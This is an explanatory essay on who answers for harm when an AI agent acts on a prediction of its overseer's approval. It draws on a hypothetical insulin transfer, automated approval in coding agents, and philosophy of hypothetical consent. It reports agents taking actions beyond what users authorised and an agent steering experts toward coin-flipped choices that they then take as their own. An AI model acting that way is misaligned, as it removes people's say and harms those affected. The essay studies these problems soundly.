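# Responsibility when an AI acts on a predicted rather than a given human judgment

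## Acting on a prediction instead of asking

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages, placing orders, deleting files and booking vans. Organisations that use them usually want a person, the overseer, to have the final say over at least some of these actions. An agent can stop before a doubtful action and ask the overseer, or it can use a model that has learned from her earlier decisions to predict what she would say, and act on that prediction. If harm follows from the prediction, it results from a decision the overseer never made, and it is unclear who has to answer for it.

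A *given judgment* is a decision that the overseer made and communicated about the act in question. A *predicted judgment* is the AI's estimate of what she would decide if it asked her, which the AI uses instead of asking. The component that produces the estimate is the *predictor*. If a manager approved a hundred shipments last year, she gave a judgment about each of them but not about today's shipment. Her record is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, of what she would say today.

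AI safety researchers had programs ask for human judgment before they had them predict it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, is dangerous where an error is irreversible, so from the 1990s on some researchers gave their programs a mentor to consult when uncertain. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) went further and replaced the human. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a program learn an Atari video game and blocked every move that counted as a catastrophe, such as steering the paddle in Pong into a forbidden zone. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate those interventions. Once it did well on examples held back from its training, "the human retires" and the Blocker takes over for good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) worked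 out mathematically when an agent should ask. The agent calculates the reward it could secure in the worst of the worlds it considers plausible, compares this with a sampled estimate of what its mentor would achieve, and defers if the mentor's figure is higher by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking falls to zero over time, while the agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor. But this agent models the mentor only to decide whether to ask; when it defers, a real mentor chooses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but that the rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's way of deciding is learnable (in a precise technical sense).

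### Why a system would predict

The most obvious reason to act on a prediction instead of asking is that asking takes a person's time. Saunders and colleagues estimated this time by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations it takes to see one catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the imitator needs to learn from. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already avoided most catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 would have shown one, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated at least a year. These figures cover only the time needed to collect enough judgments to be able to stop asking. Today's agents raise the same problem in ordinary tasks. Booking a flight may require several pieces of personal data, and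 Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that constant permission prompts are incompatible with the automation that agents are meant to provide.

Overseers are also often away, and people use agents partly so that work can continue in their absence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's programming agent, mentions one customer whose research agents run overnight and have finished code ready for review by morning. Waiting for an answer can also do harm when the matter is urgent.

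Asking also relies on people paying attention to the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, but most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one request had its real command replaced with a plainly dangerous one. 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why automated approval is now the default, and the testers had no project of their own at risk, so real users may well be more careful. These caveats are less able to explain the decline over a session.

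People seem to supervise more reliably over a short stretch. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group ruled on every action, another left that to a model, and a further group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The people who ruled on every action did at least as well as the model. The standing rules were also the users' own judgments, given in advance, but the group that wrote them blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the people who answered every prompt and about 15 points less than the model. The rules also did little to remove the need for asking, because 114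 of the 140 were set to "ask", which sent most of the dubious actions back to the users.

Prediction already works tolerably well in narrow settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, describes Hedwig, a system that uses programmers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should seek their input. Wu and colleagues predicted the decision itself. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with which tool, and built a model that predicts such choices from a person's earlier answers and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. When they counted only the predictions with a confidence score above 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests. The user would have to decide the rest, so a higher threshold reduces errors but interrupts the user more often.

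However, the researchers scored the model only on firm answers ("always share" or "never share"), which are probably easier to predict. Accuracy also varied widely between participants. One was generally willing to share data about travel and health but tended to refuse for finance and shopping, and the model's accuracy for that person was 49%, no better than chance. The Blocker had a related weakness. In the game Road Runner, an early version failed after 16 million frames, when the program it supervised found a way to die at the very top of the screen, a position that looked unlike the rest of the game. Predictors are least reliable in cases that differ from the record, and those may be the very cases in which the overseer would most have wanted a say.

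### The insulin case

Suppose a medicines distributor uses an AI agent to move stock between the places it supplies. The agent transfers the last refrigerated insulin from a village clinic to a city hospital. The distributor's dispatch manager has the final say over transfers, but she is in a meeting and the agent does not ask her. From 400 of her past decisions, it estimates a 94% chance that she would approve. The threshold for acting without her is 90%, a default that the software company chose and she left in place. A patient at the clinic who needs the insulin cannot get it and ends up in hospital.

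The numbers are plausible given what Wu and colleagues achieved, although sharing a passport number is very different from emptying a clinic's refrigerator. If the estimate is well calibrated, the manager would refuse about six in every hundred transfers that receive this score. The case leaves open whether this was one of them. The 94% measures only how likely she is to agree, not how bad the outcome would be if she would have refused, so a flat threshold of 90% treats the last insulin in a village the same way as a box of bandages.

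Several parties contributed to the transfer. The *developer* is the organisation that built the agent and its predictor. It decided that the agent could act on a prediction instead of asking, and how confident the prediction had to be. The *deployer*, here the distributor, is the organisation that put the agent to work and appointed the *overseer*, here the dispatch manager. In other settings the deployer and overseer are the same person, as when a freelance programmer runs a coding agent on her own laptop. The agent issued the order. The patient had no part in the arrangement and probably did not know it existed.

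### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling the manager "responsible for dispatch" may mean only that dispatch is her job. When we ask who is responsible for the patient's stay in hospital, the word has at least four other senses, and shifting between them causes much confusion.

*Causal responsibility* requires only having contributed to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame her. In the insulin case, the causes include the agent's order, the developer's default, the manager's decision to leave it alone and the distributor's decision to use the software. Outcomes involving computers tend to have many causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012)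 describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

*Answerability* means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one was at fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), illustrates it with Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. Although the driver did nothing wrong, it would be callous of him to shrug off the death, and the parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took. Kiener holds that a person is answerable if she caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The philosopher David Shoemaker instead ties answerability to the quality of a person's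 judgment, and he holds that the driver is not answerable for the accident because it reflects no judgment of his. Kiener's wider notion fits the insulin case better, because the patient has a claim to an explanation well before anyone has established who, if anyone, was at fault.

*Blameworthiness* also requires that the person was at fault and has no excuse, which makes her a fitting target of blame. The lorry driver is answerable but not blameworthy.

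*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even after taking due care. The distributor might therefore owe the patient money even if nobody there deserves blame. Conduct can also be blameworthy without breaking any law.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The *control condition* requires that the person had enough control over what she did, or enough freedom in doing it. The *knowledge condition*, or epistemic condition, requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing, including its likely consequences and what makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with the case of John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button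 starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he did not bother to read a conspicuous warning sign above it, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. Philosophers disagree about how much awareness the knowledge condition requires. Some say the person must be conscious that the act is wrong when she acts, while others require only a background belief or the ability to have known better.

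During the meeting, the manager neither controlled the transfer nor knew about it, so she met neither condition then. Some weeks or months earlier, though, she could have raised the threshold or asked what it would let through. Any case for blaming her has to start there, with something like John's failure to read the sign. The developer controlled the default and must have known that some predictions above 90% would be wrong, but it knew nothing about this clinic or this patient. The agent met whatever conditions a program can meet, but most philosophers would say those are not the ones that matter for blame. Some writers conclude from such mismatches between control and knowledge that nobody is responsible for certain harms.

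In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The insulin agent nominally complies with that rule, since the decision still belongs to the manager and the computer only predicts it. But the manager can object that she decided nothing that afternoon. The developer can answer that its software followed her record of 400 decisions and a threshold she had accepted, and the distributor can add that it appointed a manager so that a human being would decide. The patient could fairly ask each of them whose decision it was.

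## What exactly is being predicted

In the insulin case, the agent moved the clinic's last stock because it estimated a 94% chance that the dispatch manager would approve. That estimate doesn't specify the circumstances in which she would be answering. She might have typed "yes" after glancing at a message from the agent during the meeting, but refused if she had spent half an hour looking at the clinic's stock and patient numbers. A predictor could be estimating at least four different things, and the answer to the patient's question about whose decision it was depends on which one it estimates.

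The *on-the-spot answer* is what the overseer would say if the agent interrupted her now, given what she knows and the attention she can spare. The *informed answer* is what she would say after reflection and with all the relevant facts. Some systems instead apply a *developer's standard*, which is a set of rules written by the company that built the system about which acts are acceptable. The product then presents the result as a substitute for the user's approval. If the overseer has no view yet because she has never considered a case like this one, a predictor will still produce an answer, which is an *invented answer*.

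| What the system estimates or applies | In the insulin case | Whose judgment the transfer expresses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot answer | The manager's quick reply from the meeting | Hers, including her gaps in knowledge | Call her |
| Informed answer | Her reply after studying the clinic's situation | Her priorities, applied to the AI's view of the facts | Brief her and give her time |
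| Developer's standard | The software company's rule about transfers | The developer's, or the distributor's if it rewrote the rule | Read the rule |
| Invented answer | A reply about a trade-off she has never considered | Mostly the predictor's | Nothing to compare it with until she forms a view |

### When the AI knows more than the overseer

The data-sharing assistant that Wu and colleagues built predicts the answer people would give on the spot. It is scored only on whether it matches people's own choices, so it counts as accurate when it copies a mistake, and the participants made many. The researchers had worked out beforehand which data each task needed. No participant gave the appropriate permission every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least nine in ten types of data. Over-sharing was much more common than withholding too much. Participants shared unnecessary items about 78% of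 the time when they believed the task needed them, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. This gap suggests that people would have refused many of the requests they approved if they had known the items were unnecessary. Other differences may explain some of the gap, because the researchers did not ask the same people the same question with and without that information.

Programmers who supervise coding agents have the same problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. The form of the request also seems to matter. Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission request, but according to Anthropic they reject 39% of the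 agent's plans. Rejecting a plan may just mean that the user wants a revision, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a predictor trained on clicks on permission requests will model a much more compliant person than one trained on responses to plans.

The overseer's on-the-spot answer and her informed answer would be the same if she knew everything the AI knew and had time to think. They diverge as the AI comes to understand the matter better than she does. Suppose the agent has read that a flood has closed the road to the village, so the clinic's next delivery will be a week late. The manager has not heard this. If asked whether to move twelve vials to the hospital, she would say yes, but if someone told her about the road, she would say no. An agent that predicts her on-the-spot answer would correctly predict a yes. It would then move the vials because she did not know about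 the road, even though it could have told her. Making the agent more capable would not help, because it would predict her uninformed reply more accurately and also know more things that she does not.

Predicting what the manager would say with full information avoids this problem but moves more of the decision to the agent. The agent has to decide which facts are relevant and how certain they are, so its picture of the situation replaces hers. She contributes only how she weighs the considerations, and the agent has to estimate that too. Her part in the judgment shrinks as the agent knows more that she doesn't.

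The direction in which the two answers differ also matters. In the flooded road case, her informed answer is a refusal, so the agent holds back a transfer she would have approved. This may cause a harmful delay, but she can still order the transfer when she comes out of the meeting. Suppose instead that she would refuse if called, but the agent predicts she would agree if she understood the hospital's caseload as well as it does. If it acts on that prediction, it overrides a refusal she would actually have given, and the vials may be gone by the time she finds out. A cautious developer could let the agent proceed only when it predicts a yes to both questions. But the agent would then have to interrupt her more often as the gap between its knowledge and hers grew, while people generally expect a more capable assistant to interrupt them less.

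Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, draws a related distinction between an AI acting *for* a person, which succeeds if she feels well served, and one standing in *as* her, which succeeds if it matches what she would really say or do. Fell notes that a personal agent does both, since it serves the person by standing in as her. The developer can therefore easily change the description afterwards, saying that the agent faithfully followed the manager's habits if the transfer goes badly, or that it served her real aims if it blocks something she wanted. Unless the developer stated beforehand which answer the agent was estimating, nobody can show that either defence is wrong.

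### Automated approval in coding agents

Two of the best-known coding agents now let a model approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for Claude Code in March 2026. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It reviews actions that Codex tries to take outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent can work without permission. To illustrate the effect, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the seven cases, so users had to handle only three requests.

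The companies' descriptions suggest that the user still has a say, exercised through the system. Anthropic's first announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Both systems do, to some extent, interpret instructions that the user really gave. Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning that it should not send its changes to the shared copy of the code, the classifier that reviews its actions will block a push that it would otherwise allow.

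Much of the rest comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for Claude Code, lists many actions that the classifier blocks by default, such as releasing software to live users, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and merging code that no human has approved. The default list is the same for a nervous beginner and for an engineer who approved such actions every day last year. To remove a block, the user must be specific. "You can force-push" (overwrite the history of a shared project) is not enough, because she must also name the branch. Some blocks remain even then, and she has to leave auto mode to run the command. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but OpenAI says that the reviewer may refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

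This is hard to describe as prediction, because once the user has said yes, there is nothing left to predict about what she would say. A system that still refuses must be applying some other standard. Under the strictest rules, that standard does not seem to be her informed answer either, because the system refuses even when she has proved that she understands the danger. Such rules reflect the developer's judgment rather than the user's, though the developer may have good reasons for them, particularly where the harm would fall on someone else.

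OpenAI's tests show the same mixture. To find out whether Auto-review was too obstructive, Trębacz and colleagues checked how often it approved requests that users had approved, so the users' answers were the benchmark. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored perfectly on this test. To find out whether Auto-review refused the right things, they relied heavily on synthetic examples, because dangerous actions are rare in the company's real traffic. The researchers, not the users, decided which actions in those examples deserved a refusal.

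The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
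| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Tester and classifier agreed in 137 + 110 = 247 cases, or 23%. They would have agreed about 22% of the time if their verdicts had been unrelated and each had kept its own overall rate of refusal. A program that approved every command would have matched the testers in 910 cases, or 86%. So on dangerous commands the classifier was applying a different standard from the testers'. It predicted their answers very poorly, but it protected them far better than an accurate predictor would have.

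This would be hard to notice with routine commands, because users and the classifier both allow nearly all of them. A developer could therefore report a high overall rate of agreement without showing what the system does when the decision matters.

The results are compatible with the classifier predicting the testers' informed answers, since most people who read a plainly dangerous command carefully would presumably refuse it. Explaining the commands to the testers and asking them again would have tested this, but the published account does not mention anyone doing so. An informed answer differs from a developer's standard when a user understands a risk and wants to take it. For example, a programmer may want to throw away a day of failed, unsaved experiments. Claude Code's default rules block the usual commands for discarding such work unless she says specifically that she wants it gone.

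Anthropic had an interest in the experiment's result, and the testers had no stake in the code. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Users with their own work at risk might have refused more of the commands and so agreed with the classifier more often. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment did not measure how well the classifier would predict any particular person over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, most often because it mistook signs of approval for consent to that particular action. The article also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

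Both products let users and organisations change parts of the developer's policy, and in Codex an organisation's rules override an individual user's. If the deploying company rewrites the policy, an approval expresses that company's judgment, and if the user writes her own rules, it expresses her earlier judgment about a kind of action. Anthropic's wording has also become more accurate. The October announcement says that "an automated check reviews" the actions, and the documentation says that a second model reviews them "instead of you". Unlike "on your behalf", these phrases do not attribute the verdict to the user.

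### When the overseer has no view to predict

Research on how people form opinions suggests that an overseer often has no answer to predict and would not reach one even with better information, unlike in the cases discussed so far. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research because developers train language models on people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and usually assume that the ratings express real preferences.

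In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, as if many respondents had been choosing at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the answers don't predict what people do or what they think about related questions.

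In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose one option over another and yet assign a higher value to the one they rejected. The standard example uses two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If they had a fixed ranking in mind, the method of asking should not reverse it. Slovic later described this as the *construction of preference*. On his account, people often have no complete ranking beforehand and form a preference when they have to answer, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Wording alone can change which considerations seem relevant. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate.

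A constructed preference still carries some information. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference. A more settled preference is more stable over time and across equivalent wordings, better predicts what the person does, and fits better with her other views.

Suppose the manager's 400 past decisions were all about ordinary restocking, and none would have left anyone without medicine. She has never considered how to weigh a few villagers who have no other supply against a larger number of hospital patients. The predictor still outputs 94%, because the transfer resembles the past cases in most respects. Does any fact make it true that she would approve?

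There may be a fact about how she would reply to a particular wording at a particular moment, even if she would decide only when asked. But the agent never asked her, so there was no particular wording. She might say yes to "Top up the hospital from the clinic?" and no to "Leave the clinic without insulin?", although both describe the same transfer. If she would approve under every fair description, the prediction is true in a fairly robust sense. If her reply would change with the description, "she would approve" is incomplete, and whoever chose the description in the predictor's input helped determine the predicted answer.

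The 94% could also mean either the share of similar transfers she would approve or the share of ways of asking about this transfer that would get a yes. Her record has only one answer to one wording for each past transfer, so it can't be used to distinguish the two, and a predictor could be well calibrated on either reading.

Her settled values are a better candidate. The manager may firmly believe that nobody should go without a life-saving drug because of a stock transfer. That belief would decide the case even though she has never thought about it, and the predictor would be right or wrong about what her commitments imply. But she may believe just as firmly that scarce stock should go where it helps the most people. If she has never had to rank these two beliefs, nothing about her yet settles the matter, and the predictor's answer depends on how it happened to generalise from decisions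 about bandages and antibiotics.

Showing her the transfer afterwards and asking whether she would have decided the same way may not settle the question, because the system may itself have produced the view she reports. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if people construct their preferences while interacting with an AI system, the system helps create the signal it is supposed to follow. In that case, a high approval rate cannot show whether the system respects people's judgment or has shaped what they want.

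*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, provides experimental evidence that an agent can do this to experts. Fifty specialists in causal inference used a coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

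Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the study, contrasts this with the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The participants may have found the arguments good, which is not a failing when both options are defensible. The coin flip for the final recommendation also had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the result for the four analytical choices is strong, and an overseer is likely to have no prior view on questions of that kind. If a predictor later learned from these experts' decisions, it would treat the outcome of a coin flip as part of their judgment. The study also suggests that the informed answer is harder to test, because the overseer would often get her briefing from the AI.

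People may not notice when an agent supplies a view that they lack. Fell worked with 12 people to design agents to represent them on home energy use, a subject on which few people have settled opinions. Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. When Fell then gave the participants and the agents the same scenarios separately, the match was mixed. The agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's. With 12 participants this is only suggestive, but one would expect unwarranted decisiveness from a system that has to answer on behalf of someone who is undecided.

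Before relying on a prediction, developers could check whether the overseer has a stable view to predict. They could ask her about the same case twice, either a few months apart or in two equivalent wordings. If her answers to that kind of case are unstable, they could have the agent ask her each time. This may be worth the effort because unstable answers can change what a model learns. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

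But consistency is not enough. The same researchers point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the one the designers meant. The manager may have judged all 400 requests by whether the paperwork was in order. A predictor could then reproduce her decisions with almost no errors and still provide no information about whether a clinic should give up its last insulin.

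If the agent had called her, she might also have improvised, and her reply might have depended on how it phrased the question. But she would have been considering the actual case. She could have asked how many patients the clinic had or when its next delivery was due, or said she needed ten minutes to think. Her answer would have been a decision, and the patient could have asked her to explain it.

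## Whether "she would have approved" justifies the act

Suppose the dispatch manager comes out of her meeting, reads about the insulin transfer and says she would have approved it. Suppose also that she is right, and that she would have said yes under any fair description of the case and with all the facts. The agent's prediction was then correct, whichever of her possible answers it was estimating. The distributor may be tempted to tell the patient that the transfer was effectively approved.

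Philosophers call this kind of approval *hypothetical consent*, meaning consent that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. For example, a doctor gives an unconscious woman a blood transfusion because she would have agreed if she had been awake. Some political philosophers argue that a state may rule people who never consented to it because they would have consented if they had been rational. Many other philosophers doubt that hypothetical consent can justify anything.

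### The case against hypothetical consent

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who raised it in the 1970s against John Rawls. Rawls had argued that the principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) quotes his reasoning at length. The reasons a person would have agreed to a rule may also be good reasons to enforce it against her. An actual agreement would be a further reason, but the fact that she would have agreed is not. Stark gives the example of a woman who agrees to pay a man $25 for weeding her garden. He can demand the money afterwards. If he weeds it unasked, he can demand nothing, even if he is right that she would have agreed to pay $25.

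Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two worries about hypothetical consent. One is that consenting means using a power to change what other people may do to you or your property, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. On this view, consent that someone would have given doesn't permit anything, just as nobody gets a medal for a race she would have won.

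The other worry is that hypothetical consent does no work. The unconscious woman would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to live, or because she is afraid of death, or because there are people and projects she cares about. These are already reasons to treat her, so her hypothetical consent looks like a by-product of them. Enoch turns this worry into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the transfusion, it runs as follows:

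1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the woman's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

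Enoch accepts the argument as far as the fourth step but denies that the fifth follows. A fact can explain something even though it rests on deeper facts. For example, several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If the substance would affect an organism in the same way whichever of these structures it had, then its solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the woman might agree to the transfusion out of love for her family, out of blind obedience to doctors, or in order to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whenever she would agree, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent is what makes the treatment permissible.

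This reply works only where it doesn't matter why the person would agree. Enoch finds it plausible that the reasons don't matter when the condition is "if she had been conscious" or "if he had known the facts". This is less plausible when the condition is "if he had been rational", because someone who asks what a rational person would accept is already asking about the reasons.

### Following her values and leaving her the say

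Enoch responds to the worry about unused powers by proposing that we ask why actual consent matters in a given setting, and then whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water fails this test because we want water to drink. The result for hypothetical consent varies because consent protects two different things, both called autonomy.

He calls the first *non-alienation*, which means that a person's life fits her own deep commitments. Consider two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, a Christian Scientist on religious grounds and another patient because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that a doctor may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the believer is at least more troubling because her refusal is deeper. She sees her faith as part of who she is and wants it to guide her, while he would happily be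 rid of his fear. Treating her therefore attacks something central to her, so what she would say can matter even though she is unconscious and has exercised no power.

The second is *sovereignty*, which means having the final say. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and he may even agree with her about salt. But it is his dinner, and if he insists, she should pass the salt. What he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Similarly, a dictator whose laws happen to match everyone's deepest commitments is still a dictator, because the people have no say.

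Hypothetical consent can therefore sometimes answer a concern with non-alienation, but it can't answer a concern with sovereignty. Enoch illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend a man her book if he asked, but would resent his taking it in her absence. A perfect predictor of her answers would output "yes", but he would still have a reason not to take the book.

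Sovereignty leaves some room for interpretation. A musician who corrects an apparent slip of the pen in a score may be respecting the composer's decision, though not if the composer insists that the note is right. Similarly, an agent that fixes an obviously mistyped clinic code in one of the manager's orders may be respecting her decision. But when the agent moved the insulin, it had no order from the manager to interpret.

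Stark defends a more modest use of hypothetical consent. She agrees with Dworkin that it cannot bind anyone or license the use of force. But she argues that if suitably idealised people would choose a principle, real people have reason to accept it, and this justifies the principle. An argument of this form might support a general rule that software may move routine stock without asking. It would have to show that everyone who lives under the rule, including the patients of small clinics, has reason to accept it, and the manager's agreement would count no more than anyone else's.

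### Why an overseer's approval is not consent

All these examples concern people deciding about their own bodies, property or obligations. Consent waives a right. A woman who agrees to a transfusion waives, for that occasion, her right not to have the doctor put a needle in her arm. The dispatch manager has no comparable right to waive, because she will not be the one who goes without insulin. When she approves a transfer, she uses the authority the distributor gave her over risks to other people.

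The patient could therefore still complain even if the manager had actually approved the transfer, because it left him without a drug he needed. Only he could have waived that complaint, and nobody asked him. Telling him that the manager approved the transfer would identify who made the decision, but he would still need to hear why it was right. Telling him that she would have approved it does not even establish that someone made the decision.

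The Transitivity Argument is also harder to resist here than in the emergency room. Enoch's reply works only if it doesn't matter why the person would agree. That is plausible for the transfusion, since patients are entitled to accept treatment for poor reasons, but the manager needs good reasons to empty a clinic's refrigerator. If she would have approved after weighing both groups of patients and finding the hospital's need greater, then that need is what could justify the transfer to the man who went without. Her approval would not have justified it to him if she would have given it because the paperwork was in order.

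The manager's reasons matter less when two options are about equally good and someone has to choose. If the clinic and the hospital had equal claims, she could legitimately have chosen either, even on a hunch. But her power to settle a tie clearly has no effect until she uses it. An agent that predicts her choice may have found a sensible way to break the tie, since the predicted choice follows the distributor's usual priorities, but she still hasn't made that choice.

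A correct prediction can still be evidence. Enoch compares this with asking "What would Jesus do?" A believer can treat the answer as evidence of what is right without thinking that Jesus's doing it makes it right. A good manager's predicted approval is also evidence that a transfer is sound, though weaker evidence than her actual approval. Suppose that nine in ten of the transfers she approves are sound. If she approves this one, there is a 90% chance that it is sound. If there is a 94% chance that she would approve it, the chance that she would approve it and be right is 0.94 × 0.9, or about 85%. The overall chance that the transfer is sound is slightly higher, because she might wrongly refuse a sound one. The difference between predicted and actual approval is small when the case resembles those in the record. It could be much larger for a transfer of a clinic's last insulin, because the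 94% estimate is least reliable there and because a manager who received the request might have phoned the clinic and learned something new.

Applying Enoch's test to approval means asking why a distributor would want a manager's actual approval. One reason is to catch mistakes, which an accurate prediction of what she would say if fully informed can partly do. Another is to ensure that someone has thought about the case and can explain the decision to the people it affects. A prediction cannot ensure this, because no person thought about the transfer. The distributor may also have promised its clinics that a human being decides such things, and it does not keep that promise if software correctly predicts what that person would have decided.

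The manager's own sovereignty is minor by comparison. She has her say over dispatch for the benefit of other people, unlike Enoch's say over his own dinner. She may be annoyed that the agent bypassed her, but the patients have more to lose.

Things are different when the overseer is also the person affected. Suppose a freelance programmer dreads deleting files, though she finds this silly, and her agent deletes thousands of duplicates from her laptop overnight. The agent acted in line with her deeper wishes, which counts in its favour on Enoch's account. She can still object that it was her laptop and her decision. Enoch also allows that hypothetical consent may make a wrong less serious without making it permissible, which seems to fit this case.

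If she had switched on automatic deletion beforehand, she would have given actual consent. Stark distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent to something that may or may not come up, such as promising a friend a lift to the airport if her car hasn't been repaired by then. Someone who knowingly turns on automated approval has given this second kind of consent, although it may be unclear how much she agreed to, a question that agency law treats in detail. The manager who left the threshold at 90% may also have consented in this way, but she could do so only for herself and, within limits, for the distributor, not for the patient.

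### Predicting what patients would choose

Medical ethicists have argued about predicted choices for longer than AI researchers have, because many patients cannot decide for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key decisions when they are due. Doctors and relatives are supposed to follow a widely accepted order. They first follow any wishes the patient stated in advance, for example in a written directive. If she stated none, they try to use her values and past choices to work out what she would have wanted. If they know too little about her for that, they do what is best for her.

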